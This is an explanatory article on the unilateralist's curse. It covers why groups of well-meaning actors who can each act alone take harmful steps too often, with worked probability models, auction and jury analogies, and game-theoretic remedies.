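# The unilateralist's curse: when any one actor can take a risky step alone

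## What is the unilateralist's curse?

The unilateralist's curse is a group decision problem that arises when any one of several parties can take a step that affects them all, and each decides for itself whether the step is a good idea. Suppose that twenty states can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere, and each studies the question separately. Nineteen conclude that the cooling would do more harm than good, and they hold back. The twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, and the temperature falls by almost one degree for everybody, including the nineteen states that decided against it.

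Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this hypothetical case to introduce a more exact claim. Assume that all twenty states want only the common good. Assume also that their estimates are unbiased, so that a state is no more likely to rate the step too high than too low, and that their errors are independent, so that one state's mistake gives no clue to another's. Even then, the group will take harmful steps too often, and the problem gets worse as the number of states grows. The curse is this group-level bias towards action.

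Unbiased errors add up to a bias because the two kinds of error have unequal consequences. A single over-optimistic state is enough to bring about a harmful step, whereas the world misses a beneficial one only if all twenty states are too pessimistic at once. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, extends the example by supposing that most cities could afford the spraying too. With so many actors able to start, someone will almost certainly do so, even if most of the world thinks it a terrible idea.

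The name comes from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. A draft existed by 27 December 2012, when Sandberg (2012) described the results of "our paper" in *Unilateralist*, a message to a mailing list. Sandberg admitted to an intuitive dislike of the paper's conclusion, which favours deferring to consensus over acting alone. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralists Curse* (Armstrong, 2012), a technical report, already used the name. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) set out the full argument in a working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*. Most people cite the version by Bostrom and colleagues in the journal *Social Epistemology*, which appeared online in January 2016.

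### What the claim assumes

A *unilateralist situation* is one in which each member of a group can take a step, or block it, whatever the others want. The definition includes blocking because a single mistaken refusal can stop a good plan, just as a single mistaken approval can start a bad one. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth of Baldr, a dead god whom the goddess of the underworld promised to release if every object in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed in the underworld.

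The claim concerns groups of *naive actors*. An actor is any person, firm, laboratory or state able to take the step, and a naive one acts whenever its own estimate of the step's value is positive. It leaves out the evidence that the others' inaction provides about the step, though it may have spent years on climate modelling and may be scrupulous about the uncertainties. As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose the "principle of conformity", under which actors should become less ready to act alone until the group-level bias is gone.

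The step must also have a *common value*, meaning that its true value is the same for everyone and the actors differ only in their estimates of it. The term comes from the economics of auctions, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) explains it with two lots. One is dinner with a celebrity at a charity auction. Its value to a bidder is a matter of taste, so the other bidders' valuations give no reason to revise it. The other is a raw diamond that dealers want to cut and resell. Its resale value is the same whoever wins, so each dealer could judge it better after seeing the others' estimates. Most real lots have both kinds of value. A company bidding for a gas field cares about the size of the reservoir, which is the same for every bidder, and about its own extraction cost, which differs between bidders.

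Actors may also disagree because the step is good for some of them and bad for others. This is a case of *differing preferences*, the counterpart of the celebrity dinner. Suppose the twentieth state is hot and dry and would benefit from a cooler planet. If it is right about that, the other nineteen can object that it is wronging them, but not that it has miscalculated, and their refusals give it no information that should change its mind. This is a conflict of interests, which the curse in its strict sense doesn't cover. From outside, it can look identical to the curse because in both cases one state goes ahead while nineteen protest.

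Bostrom and colleagues leave open what the common good consists of. In a note to the working paper, they allow that the distribution of wellbeing may count and that some things may have value apart from wellbeing. They do require that the step's value be the same whoever takes it. They also set self-interested actors aside as a separate case, since such an actor can go wrong either because its interests diverge from everyone else's or because it overestimates its own gain.

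Assuming that errors are unbiased isolates the effect. If actors lean towards optimism, even a single actor will take bad steps, which is a real but different problem. If they lean towards pessimism, adding actors still raises the chance that somebody goes ahead wrongly, so long as errors that large are possible, but over some range the curse would usefully offset the excess caution. The working paper suggests that this may be rare and gives no evidence either way, and the concession seems bigger than its place in a footnote implies. The effect also depends on how independent the errors are. If all twenty states relied on the same climate model, their errors would be correlated, and in the extreme case the twenty would behave like one.

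The argument applies even to steps that can be undone, but the problem is worse when a step is *irreversible*, meaning that nobody can undo it. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, a sports team is planning a surprise party for its coach, and one player decides it would be more fun to tell the coach beforehand. Once the coach knows, the surprise can't be restored. When a step can be undone, the group has a chance to notice the mistake and prevent later harm. But undoing the step uses up resources, and some of the harm may occur before anyone notices it. If the optimist remains convinced, it can also take the step again as soon as the others have undone it, which leads to what Bostrom and colleagues describe as a costly tug-of-war.

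### The winner's curse

The name deliberately echoes the *winner's curse*, the tendency of the winning bidder in an auction to have overestimated what the item is worth. Suppose five oil companies bid for the right to drill a tract that is worth $10 million to whichever of them gets it. None of them knows its value, and their geologists estimate it at $7, $9, $10, $11 and $13 million. The average estimate is exactly right, but if each company bids its own estimate, the one that bids $13 million wins the auction and loses $3 million. If they all play safe and bid $1 million below their estimates, the same company wins and still loses $2 million. This can happen even when all the geologists are competent, because the company with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is usually too high.

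The idea of the winner's curse started in the oil industry. Three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described it in 1971, in an article that AAPG Explorer's *bidding science saved* credits with the first use of the term. The economist Richard Thaler, who later made it famous, recounts in Michigan Public's *How to avoid 'The Winner's Curse'* (2025) that the companies kept finding less oil than they had expected in the plots they won, and realised that their bidding was at fault, not their geology. The number of rivals matters a good deal. In a passage that Thaler (1988) quotes, the engineers wrote that a company that beats two or three others may feel fine about it, but one that beats fifty should feel "ill".

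Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, tested this on 419 business students in Boston. They auctioned jars of coins and batches of paper clips to groups of 4 to 26 students, who knew how many rivals they faced but not that each lot was worth $8. The students greatly underestimated the value, guessing $5.13 on average, but the winning bid still averaged $10.01, a loss of about two dollars. Students facing many rivals bid no more cautiously than those facing few, and each extra bidder added roughly 18 cents to the average winning bid.

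The highest of several unbiased estimates tends to be too high as a matter of arithmetic, but how far people fail to allow for this varies and has to be measured. The experiment is good evidence that untrained people fail to allow for it, though the averages somewhat overstate the effect. A few extremely high bids pulled them up, and in 22 of the 48 auctions the typical winner paid less than $8. Evidence from the field was weaker still when Bazerman and Samuelson wrote. They cite estimates from the 1970s that the US government received about the full value of its offshore tracts, which would mean that the oil companies as a whole were not overpaying.

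Among the twenty states, the one that acts is like the winning bidder. Its estimate is the most favourable and therefore the most likely to be too high. Adding more states makes the problem worse, as adding more bidders does.

However, a bidder wants a purchase that is worth the price to itself, whereas each actor in a unilateralist situation wants what is best for all. An oil company that overpays bears the loss itself, and if it keeps overpaying it will learn or go bankrupt. When the twentieth state errs, the nineteen that judged correctly suffer along with it. A wary bidder can also lower its bid, but the state faces a yes-or-no choice, so it can express caution only by demanding a larger apparent benefit before it acts. Finally, somebody normally wins an auction, while the spraying goes ahead only if at least one estimate comes out above zero. This gives a group of naive actors some protection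 against plainly terrible steps, but much less against steps that are only somewhat bad, where an ordinary error is enough to make the value look positive.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Large groups can judge well when they decide by majority vote, as a famous result published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 shows. Suppose people vote on a question with a right answer. If each is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority is more reliable than a single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, if jurors are each right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among five gets the verdict right about 68 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among 101 about 98 per cent.

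Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse as in a sense the obverse of this theorem, which they restate in terms of averages instead of votes. As the number of independent estimates grows, their average gets closer to the truth, while the highest estimate gets further from it. In the oil auction, the average was exactly right and the highest was 3 million over. Suppose errors follow a bell curve and a single estimate is typically off by one unit. The average of five estimates is then typically off by a little under half a unit, and the average of a hundred by a tenth. The highest of five is too high by about 1.2 units on average, and the highest of a hundred by about 2.5.

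The same people with the same evidence can be very reliable or very unreliable, depending on how their opinions turn into a decision. If any one of those five jurors, each right 60 per cent of the time, could convict alone, the group would convict an innocent defendant 92 per cent of the time.

Condorcet's conditions are also less strict than they seem. The working paper cites later results showing that it is enough for jurors to be right more than half the time on average, even if some aren't, and that some correlation between votes does no harm. This suggests that a group facing the curse will often have the knowledge needed to avoid a bad step. The nineteen cautious states have that knowledge between them, but they have no way to use it to prevent the step.

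### Thomas Austin's rabbits

For a historical case where acting alone clearly turned out badly, Bostrom and colleagues go to Australia. In the middle of the nineteenth century, on their account, the country had virtually no wild rabbits, though many people were in a position to introduce them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home", besides some hunting. The rabbits multiplied, destroyed large areas of farmland and became the country's most reviled pest. (The quotation should be handled with care. The working paper takes it from a *National Geographic* article of 2007, almost a century and a half after the event.)

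The case has several features of the unilateralist's curse. One man could act without anyone else's agreement, and the damage fell on people who had no say. The release was also practically irreversible, because the rabbits were easy to remove only while there were a few of them on one estate, before they spread across the continent. If the quotation is genuine, he also sincerely underestimated the harm, which is the kind of mistake that leads to the curse.

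The rabbit example has no known equivalent of the other nineteen states. The curse requires that others considered the same step and held back because they judged it harmful, so that the one who acted was the most optimistic of many. Bostrom and colleagues say only that others *could* have brought in rabbits. Perhaps some thought about it and feared for the crops. Perhaps it never occurred to them, or they didn't care for hunting, in which case their inaction gave Austin no warning. His motives don't fit neatly either, because the model is about people pursuing the common good, and a touch of home and some sport are largely private pleasures. The example also comes from a search for disasters, which would be unlikely to include a release of a few animals that died out over the first winter. It can therefore show that one person's misjudgement may be enough to harm a whole country, but not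 how often that happens.

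## How likely is a mistaken action, and what makes it more likely?

For actors who fit the assumptions of the curse, a short calculation gives the probability that one actor's misjudgement leads to harm, which a single case such as Austin's can't show. The calculation also shows which features of a situation matter most.

Bostrom and colleagues consider $N$ actors and a step whose true value is $V^{\ast}$, which is negative if the step does more harm than good. Nobody knows $V^{\ast}$, but each actor has an estimate equal to $V^{\ast}$ plus an error. The errors are independent and follow the same distribution, and $F(x)$ is the probability that an error is at most $x$.

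If the step is harmful, a naive actor goes ahead only when its error is positive and big enough to outweigh the harm, which means an error larger than $-V^{\ast}$. The probability that a given actor makes this mistake is

$$p = 1 - F(-V^{\ast}).$$

The group avoids the step only if every actor's error stays below that limit. Because the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply, so all $N$ actors hold back with probability $F(-V^{\ast})^N$. The probability that at least one goes ahead is therefore

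$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N = 1 - F(-V^{\ast})^N.$$

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. A single actor then goes ahead 15.9 per cent of the time. The probability that at least one actor goes ahead is 29 per cent with two actors, 49.9 per cent with four and 57.8 per cent with five. (Bostrom and colleagues write that it passes 50 per cent at four actors, but the exact figure is slightly lower.) With the twenty states in the spraying example it is 96.8 per cent, even though each state judges correctly 84 per cent of the time.

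### The number of actors

$P$ rises with every actor added and approaches 1, because the chance that nobody makes the mistake, $(1-p)^N$, shrinks towards zero. The only exception in Bostrom and colleagues' proof is when errors have an upper limit and the harm is larger than that limit, because then nobody can make a bad enough mistake, however many actors there are. When $p$ is small, $P$ is roughly $N$ times $p$, so a mistake that one actor makes once in a thousand times happens about once in fifty times with twenty actors.

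Extra actors also make it less likely that everyone passes up a good step. If the true value is +1, a single naive actor wrongly holds back 15.9 per cent of the time, whereas five all hold back only once in ten thousand times. Whether extra actors do harm on balance depends on what kinds of steps come up. If steps worth +1 and −1 are equally common, the average gain per step is 0.34 with one naive actor. It is still 0.34 with two, because the extra mistakes exactly cancel the extra successes. The average falls from the third actor onward, to 0.21 with five actors and 0.02 with twenty, which is close to the zero average from taking every step without evaluating it.

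All these figures are for naive actors, and real people are a little more careful. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Some were scenario studies with elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and others were economic games with laypeople. In each, everyone able to bring about an event had the same goal but different information. People often went ahead when the event looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more, so they acted too often. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes held them back from steps that looked good. The first tendency was usually stronger, but the second reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

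That exception matters for catastrophic risks, where both conditions may hold. In the model, modest caution can halve the probability of a mistake, which falls from 58 to 29 per cent if five actors go ahead only when their estimate exceeds 0.5 instead of zero.

### The size of the errors

With bell-curve errors, $P$ depends on the harm only through its ratio to the standard deviation, so doubling the standard deviation has the same effect as halving the harm. In the example with five actors, doubling the standard deviation raises the probability of a mistake from 58 to 84 per cent, and halving it lowers the probability to 11 per cent. Doubling the number of actors to ten, with the original standard deviation, raises the probability to 82 per cent. Better research can therefore reduce the risk as much as restricting access can, provided it makes the errors smaller and doesn't just make the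 actors more confident.

### Shared errors

When all the states share a single error, $P$ stays at 15.9 per cent however many there are. Most real cases probably lie between this and full independence. To work one out, split each actor's error into a part that everyone shares and a part of its own. If any two actors' errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of actor $i$ is

$$d_i = \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,W_i\right),$$

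where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, $U$ is the shared part, $W_i$ is the actor's own part, and all the $U$ and $W_i$ are independent with a standard deviation of 1. For any fixed value $u$ of the shared part, the errors that remain are independent, so their probabilities multiply as before. Averaging over all values of $u$ then gives

$$P = 1 - \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{-V^{\ast}/\sigma - \sqrt{\rho}\,u}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)\right]^N \phi(u)\,du,$$

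where $\Phi$ is the bell curve's distribution function and $\phi$ its density. Statisticians use the same device when they compare several treatments with one control group, since a fluke in the control group affects every comparison. Ivanchenko and Yamnenko (2026), in *Dunnett's and Tukey's procedures under mixed model covariance structures*, set out the formula for that purpose.

If the actors' errors have a correlation of one half and the true value is −1, the probability of a mistaken action, $P$, is about 41 per cent for five actors and 65 per cent for twenty. Twenty such actors are about as likely to produce a mistake as six whose errors are independent. $P$ still approaches certainty as the group grows, but much more slowly than it does with independent errors.

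The figures for independent errors are therefore best taken as an upper limit, because some correlation seems to be normal even among careful experts. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, found that physics measurements of the same quantity agree more closely if they were published around the same time, which suggests that common methods or expectations influenced them. Bailey found no such pattern in medicine. However, when the shared part of the error is optimistic, most of the group is wrong at once, and consulting the others doesn't help.

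### Repeated chances to act

An actor that decides against an irreversible step can usually reconsider later, but one that takes it can't undo it. If five actors each consider the step four times, with independent errors each time, they have twenty chances to make a mistake, and the probability of at least one mistake is again 96.8 per cent.

The effect of repetition depends on what the actors do with their earlier estimates. A single state that makes a new estimate every year and forgets the old ones has an 82 per cent chance of spraying within ten years. If it averages all its estimates so far, the chance that it ever sprays is only about 20 per cent, however long it continues. Most of that risk comes in the first year, when it has only one estimate. This fits a result by Stickler and colleagues (2023), who modelled decision-makers that gather partly shared evidence over time and commit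 to a choice once the evidence passes a threshold. Early decisions in their model are less likely to be correct, and in a unilateralist situation the first decision to go ahead determines the outcome.

Repetition also makes a mistake more likely when the steps are different. If a field of research produces one tempting but harmful project a year, each project may be unlikely to go ahead, but the field may still carry out several over many years.

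### Who builds the capability

So far $N$ has been the number of actors able to take the step, as if ability were a matter of chance. But an actor often has to build the capability first, and it is unlikely to do so if it already thinks the step is a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues mention that this might skew a vote among capable actors, and it also affects how to count those actors.

Suppose that none of the twenty states has suitable aircraft yet, and that each decides whether to build a fleet based on its first estimate. If the true value is −1, about three of them will build one on average. Those states rate the spraying at about +0.5, because states with lower estimates chose not to build. An observer who sees three capable states and puts $N = 3$ into the formula gets a risk of 40 per cent. But these states already favour the spraying, and the probability that at least one of the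 original twenty would build a fleet was 97 per cent. $N$ should be the number of states that could have developed the capability, which is harder to find out because those that decided against it leave little evidence of their decision.

The three builders may have learned things while building that outsiders don't know, so we can't conclude that they are simply the three most mistaken states. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge a version of this in a note on dangerous research, where outsiders can't judge a discovery properly without being told what it is. Whether the builders' knowledge or their mistakes have the larger effect will vary from case to case, but agreement among those who chose to build is weak evidence that the step is safe.

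### How much harm to expect

A high probability of a mistake matters less if the mistake does little damage. The expected loss is the probability $P$ multiplied by the size of the harm. The table gives it for five independent actors, first with bell-curve errors and then with *fat-tailed* errors, which means that very large errors are much more common than a bell curve would predict. (The fat-tailed columns use a Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom. Its middle is only slightly wider than that of the bell curve.)

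| True value | Probability of mistake, bell curve | Expected loss, bell curve | Probability of mistake, fat tails | Expected loss, fat tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 84% | 0.42 | 87% | 0.43 |
| −1 | 58% | 0.58 | 69% | 0.69 |
| −2 | 11% | 0.22 | 38% | 0.76 |
| −3 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 22% | 0.65 |
| −5 | 0.00014% | 0.000007 | 9% | 0.45 |
| −10 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 2.4% | 0.24 |

If actors' errors follow a bell curve, the expected loss is largest when the harm is about one standard deviation of those errors. Less harmful steps go ahead very often but do little damage. A disastrous step, with harm ten times the size of a typical error, is so unlikely to be taken that its expected loss is close to zero. Adding actors doesn't change this pattern much. With twenty, the peak moves only to a harm of about 1.4 standard deviations.

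This is a problem for applying the curse to catastrophes, as most people who discuss it do. Under the standard assumptions, a group of well-meaning actors will do many mildly harmful things but almost never a terrible one. Bostrom and colleagues don't point this out, but it is true of their figures, which all use bell-curve errors. The case for worrying about disasters depends on actors' errors being either fat-tailed or very large.

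Fat-tailed errors make very harmful steps more likely to go ahead. With such errors and twenty actors, a step worth −10 goes ahead about 9 per cent of the time, which is a serious risk. But the expected loss eventually declines as the harm grows. It keeps rising only if the probability of an error larger than $x$ falls more slowly than $1/x$, which is an extremely fat tail.

If the typical error grows in proportion to the harm, the ratio between them stays the same, and so does $P$, the probability of a mistaken action. Five actors facing a step worth −10, with errors that have a standard deviation of 10, are as likely to make the mistake as in the original example, at 58 per cent, but the expected loss is ten times as large.

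### Are errors about novel risks that large?

There is good evidence from measurement that errors have fat tails. Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields, and compared each with other measurements of the same quantity. If scientists' stated uncertainties were accurate and errors followed a bell curve, two results would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty in fewer than one in a million comparisons. In medicine, 2 per cent of comparisons differed by that much. When laboratories measured the same sample without knowing what the answer should be, 12 per cent did. The tails Bailey estimates for individual measurements are about as fat as those in the table, and fatter in some fields, though none is so fat that the expected loss would keep growing.

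Experience seems to make extreme errors rarer, but only in some kinds of work. The most experienced national laboratories rarely disagreed by extreme amounts about physical standards such as mass and length, but they did no better than other laboratories in chemical analyses such as measuring mercury in salmon. A novel intervention is even less like a routine measurement, because nobody has observed its effects. Extreme errors are probably no rarer there, although Bailey's data can't show this directly.

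One reason for fat tails is that an analysis can be wrong in its basic approach, not just its details. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk assessment gives the probability of disaster assuming its argument is sound. Suppose a safety report puts that probability at one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If a flawed argument would mean a one in a thousand chance of disaster, the real risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and concludes that the upper limit on the collider's risk comes mostly from the chance that the safety assessment is mistaken.

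One objection is that the same reasoning would cast doubt on the safety of dropping a pencil, since nobody can rule out a flaw in the argument that it is safe. *Probing the Improbable* replies in part that even a reader who is very sceptical of this reasoning has to take it seriously. In the example above, someone 90 per cent confident that the report's figure should stand would still arrive at a risk a hundred times higher than reported.

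The model can include the same idea if we assume that one estimate in a hundred rests on a basic mistake that makes its typical error ten times as large. With twenty actors, the probability that someone takes a step worth −10 then rises from almost zero to about 3 per cent.

*Tail risks*, meaning small chances of extreme harm, are a more specific reason to expect very large errors. The value of a step is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose a step brings a benefit of 1 but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss of 2,000. Its value is −1, which is in the range where mistakes are common, even though the possible loss is catastrophic. An actor that puts the chance at one in ten thousand will value the same step at +0.8 and go ahead. If the possible loss were 20,000, the same proportional mistake about the probability would distort the value ten times as much.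 Errors therefore plausibly grow with the stakes, at least where nobody can estimate the probability well.

Armstrong argues that actors usually disagree widely about tail risks, because there is little data and their conclusions depend heavily on which model they use. This disagreement makes the curse stronger. Institutions are also less likely to catch the mistake, because extreme disasters are rare and people forget them. Armstrong's example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous to study them. When critics challenged this work, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. Those procedures are meant for ordinary research, not for research with a small chance of causing a pandemic.

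Armstrong offers this as an argument and gives no measurements, but the emphasis on actors coming to *different* views is important. Large errors don't produce the curse if every actor makes the same one. The curse is worst when some actors have seen a danger and others have not. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, write that analysts haven't anticipated many of the risks of the most advanced AI systems. If nobody has thought of a particular harm, every actor will overestimate the value of the step. That is dangerous, but a single actor would make the same mistake, so reducing the number of actors would do little good.

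The bell-curve columns of the table are about right if well-meaning people's errors in judging a step are small compared with the harm it would do. That seems reasonable for familiar dangers whose harm is widely understood, such as poisoning a reservoir, which an altruist would have to be wildly wrong to think a good idea. It is much less convincing for a step that nobody has taken before, where even experts have only models to go on and those models disagree.

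## Would a rational and well-meaning actor avoid the mistake?

A naive actor asks whether its own evidence suggests the step is good. It would do better to ask what the step would be worth if nobody else took it.

If any of the twenty states that could cool the planet is going to spray, the others' decisions change nothing, because the temperature will fall regardless. A state's decision matters only if the other nineteen all hold back, in which case that state is *decisive*, or *pivotal*. Each state should therefore judge the value of spraying on the assumption that nineteen others, as competent and well-meaning as itself, considered the same question and decided against it. If they did, its own mildly favourable estimate is probably mistaken.

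The state can apply this remedy without communicating with the others. It only has to suppose that they all held back, because its own choice makes no difference if any of them acts.

### From bid shading to a threshold for action

Bostrom and colleagues take the idea from auctions. A bidder who understands the winner's curse bids less than its own estimate, which economists call *bid shading*. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner’s Curse*, give a formula for a simple case, in which each bidder's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true value. If a bidder with estimate $x$ has the highest of $n$ estimates, it should expect the item to be worth

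$$x - \frac{n-1}{n+1}\,\varepsilon.$$

Suppose oil companies' estimates can be off by up to $10 million, and one company values a tract at $50 million. If it outbids three rivals, it should expect the tract to be worth $44 million. If it outbids six, it should expect $42.5 million. In practice the company will bid even less so that it can make a profit, but a state that wants only the common good doesn't need to make that second reduction.

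Just as a bidder can bid lower, a state deciding whether to spray can set a higher threshold for acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a particular case. As before, each actor's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The true value of the step now also comes from a bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. All the actors know this and the number of actors, and each goes ahead if its estimate is above the same threshold $T$. The best threshold is 0 for a single actor, 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.

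The best threshold is the point at which a decisive actor would be indifferent:

$$E\left[V^{\ast} \mid \text{own estimate} = T,\ \text{all other estimates} < T\right] = 0.$$

A lone actor whose estimate is 1 should expect a true value of 0.5, because values near zero are more common to begin with and half of a high estimate is typically error. If three others with the same threshold have chosen not to act, the expected value falls to zero.

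The table compares naive actors with actors who use the best threshold. (The row for twenty actors extends the same calculation.)

| Actors | Best threshold | Someone takes a step worth −1: naive | Someone takes a step worth −1: best threshold | Everyone misses a step worth +1: best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 29% | 12% | 10% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 9% | 6% |
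| 20 | 1.84 | 97% | 4% | 1% |

Unlike naive actors, those who use the best threshold make fewer mistakes of both kinds as the group grows. On these assumptions the curse disappears, even though the actors never communicate. This result depends heavily on the bell curve, as a second model shows.

### A model with two signals

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, applies Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 model of jury voting to the curse. It uses an example from Bostrom and colleagues, in which scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and each must decide whether to publish. Publication might help people build a weapon or defend against one.

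There are $n$ scientists who all want the same outcome, and any one of them can publish alone. Publishing is either good or bad, with equal probability. Each scientist gets a private signal, "good" or "bad", that is correct with probability $p$. Given the truth, the signals are independent. Suppose for now that wrongly publishing is as bad as wrongly withholding, so a scientist wants publication whenever it is more likely to be good than bad.

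If everyone simply follows their own signal, no individual has reason to keep doing so. Suppose there are fifteen scientists with 75 per cent accurate signals, and one of them gets a good signal. If she is decisive, the other fourteen have stayed silent, which means that all fourteen got bad signals. Her one good signal cancels one of theirs, leaving thirteen, each of which makes it three times as likely that publication is bad. In general, the probability that publication is good is

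$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{n-2}},$$

which here is about one in 1.6 million. She should stay silent, whatever her signal. In the language of game theory, naive action is not a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. (This holds for three or more actors. With two, the signals cancel exactly and she is indifferent.)

Always staying silent isn't an equilibrium either, although the argument so far seems to imply that a rational scientist would never publish. The other scientists can reason in the same way, and if they all stay silent whatever their signals, their silence is no longer evidence of anything. A scientist with a good signal should then publish, since the signal is right three times out of four. Anyone who follows the argument step by step will therefore go back and forth between publishing and staying silent.

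The way out is for scientists with good signals to publish only some of the time. Let $a$ be the probability that a scientist with a good signal publishes, while those with bad signals never do. A given scientist then stays silent with probability $1 - pa$ if publication is good, and with probability $1 - (1-p)a$ if it is bad. Silence is slightly more likely in the bad case, so it is weak evidence against publishing. In equilibrium, the combined silence of the $n-1$ others must exactly offset one good signal, because only an indifferent person is willing to leave the decision to chance:

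$$\frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{1-pa}{1-(1-p)a}\right)^{n-1} = \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Here $q$ is the probability of a good outcome above which the scientists want publication, so it is one half when the two mistakes are equally costly. Solving for $a$ gives

$$a = \frac{1-r}{p-(1-p)r}, \qquad r = \left(\frac{q(1-p)}{(1-q)p}\right)^{1/(n-1)}.$$

If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the answer is 0 or 1.

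For the fifteen scientists, $a$ is about 15 per cent. Each silence then lowers the odds that publication is good by only about 8 per cent, but fourteen silences together cut the odds to a third, exactly cancelling the tripling from one good signal.

The result is much better than with naive actors, but not very good:

| How the fifteen decide | Harmful step taken | Good step missed | Average of the two |
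|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own signal | 98.7% | almost never | 49% |
| Each acts on 15% of good signals | 43% | 18% | 30% |
| One of them decides alone | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The essay describes rational unilateralists as "still rather lousy", and the table supports this. Fifteen careful scientists who can't talk to each other do worse than a single scientist who follows her own signal, who is wrong only a quarter of the time. Adding more scientists barely changes this, as the probability that someone takes a harmful step settles at about 42 per cent and the probability of missing a good one at about 19 per cent. So rationality removes the near-certainty of a mistake but leaves a large risk of one. A majority vote using the same signals is almost always right.

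The scientists can reduce the risk of harm by demanding more confidence. If they want publication only when it is at least 70 per cent likely to be good, the probability of a harmful publication falls from 43 to 12 per cent, but they miss two thirds of the good ones. That trade-off may well be worthwhile for a discovery that might help someone build a weapon.

### Why the two models disagree

Careful actors do better as their number grows in the bell-curve model but not in the two-signal model, because the bell-curve model sets no limit on how strong one actor's evidence can be. In the two-signal model, the strongest evidence a scientist can have is a good signal that is right 75 per cent of the time, which triples the odds that the step is good. In the bell-curve model, an estimate of +5 is about 22,000 times as likely if the step is worth +1 as if it is worth −1. When twenty actors examine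 a step that really is good, one of them will probably get an estimate high enough to justify acting despite the others' silence.

Fat-tailed errors remove this advantage. With the fat-tailed distribution from the previous section's table, an estimate of +5 is only about three times as likely if the step is worth +1 as if it is worth −1, and no estimate is more than about seven times as likely. Beyond a certain point, a higher estimate is weaker evidence because it is more likely to be the result of a large error. The two-signal model is therefore the better guide for novel and dangerous steps, where there is reason to expect fat tails. People also invoke the curse most often for these steps, so the optimistic figures for careful actors mostly apply to cases where the curse is less of a concern.

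### Armstrong's theorem

In both models, the best rule for the group, among rules that everyone follows alike, is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no individual has reason to abandon it if the others keep following it. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, proved that this holds whenever the actors have the same preferences, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and cannot communicate.

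The proof uses the fact that the group's expected result changes linearly with each actor's strategy when the others' strategies stay fixed. This is because the step fails to happen only if every actor holds back, and the probability of that is a product with one factor for each actor. Suppose all $n$ actors use the best shared strategy, but one of them could improve the result by changing its strategy in some direction. Because the actors are identical, if all of them made a change $1/n$ as large in that direction, the result would improve about as much, provided the change was small. That would contradict the assumption that the shared strategy was the best one, so no single actor can improve on it.

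This is reassuring because it means well-meaning actors don't face a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each actor does better by breaking the rule that is best for all. An actor that understands the situation doesn't need a promise or punishment to make it follow the rule.

The equilibrium can be fragile, though. Armstrong also shows that if the best shared strategy involves chance, a single actor can change her own probabilities without affecting the expected result. If fourteen of the fifteen scientists kept to 15 per cent, the other could publish every time she got a good signal and the group would do no worse on average. But if all fifteen did this, they would be naive actors again and publish 98.7 per cent of the harmful papers.

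The theorem also covers only cases where everyone uses the same strategy. Armstrong notes that the group might do better if its members had different roles, and in the two-signal model it does. If one scientist follows her own signal and the other fourteen never publish, the average error is 25 per cent instead of 30. The others have no reason to publish when she doesn't, because her silence means her signal was bad, and a good signal of their own would only cancel it. But the fifteen would have to agree on who decides, and identical actors who can't communicate have no way to do that.

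### What an actor has to know

To use this remedy, an actor has to estimate several things it may never be told, including how many others could take the step. Suppose the fifteen scientists wrongly believe there are only five of them. Each will then publish 43 per cent of the time after a good signal, and the group will publish 82 per cent of the harmful papers. If they believe there are fifty, the group will fail to publish 61 per cent of the good ones.

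Oil companies may have made this mistake. Kagel and Levin describe a 1987 study by Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, who found that in early sales of American offshore leases, winning companies lost money on average on tracts that drew seven or more bids. Most tracts drew fewer than six, so a company could have allowed correctly for the number of rivals it expected and still paid too much when more turned up. Hendricks and co-authors preferred this explanation to the idea that the companies had ignored the winner's curse.

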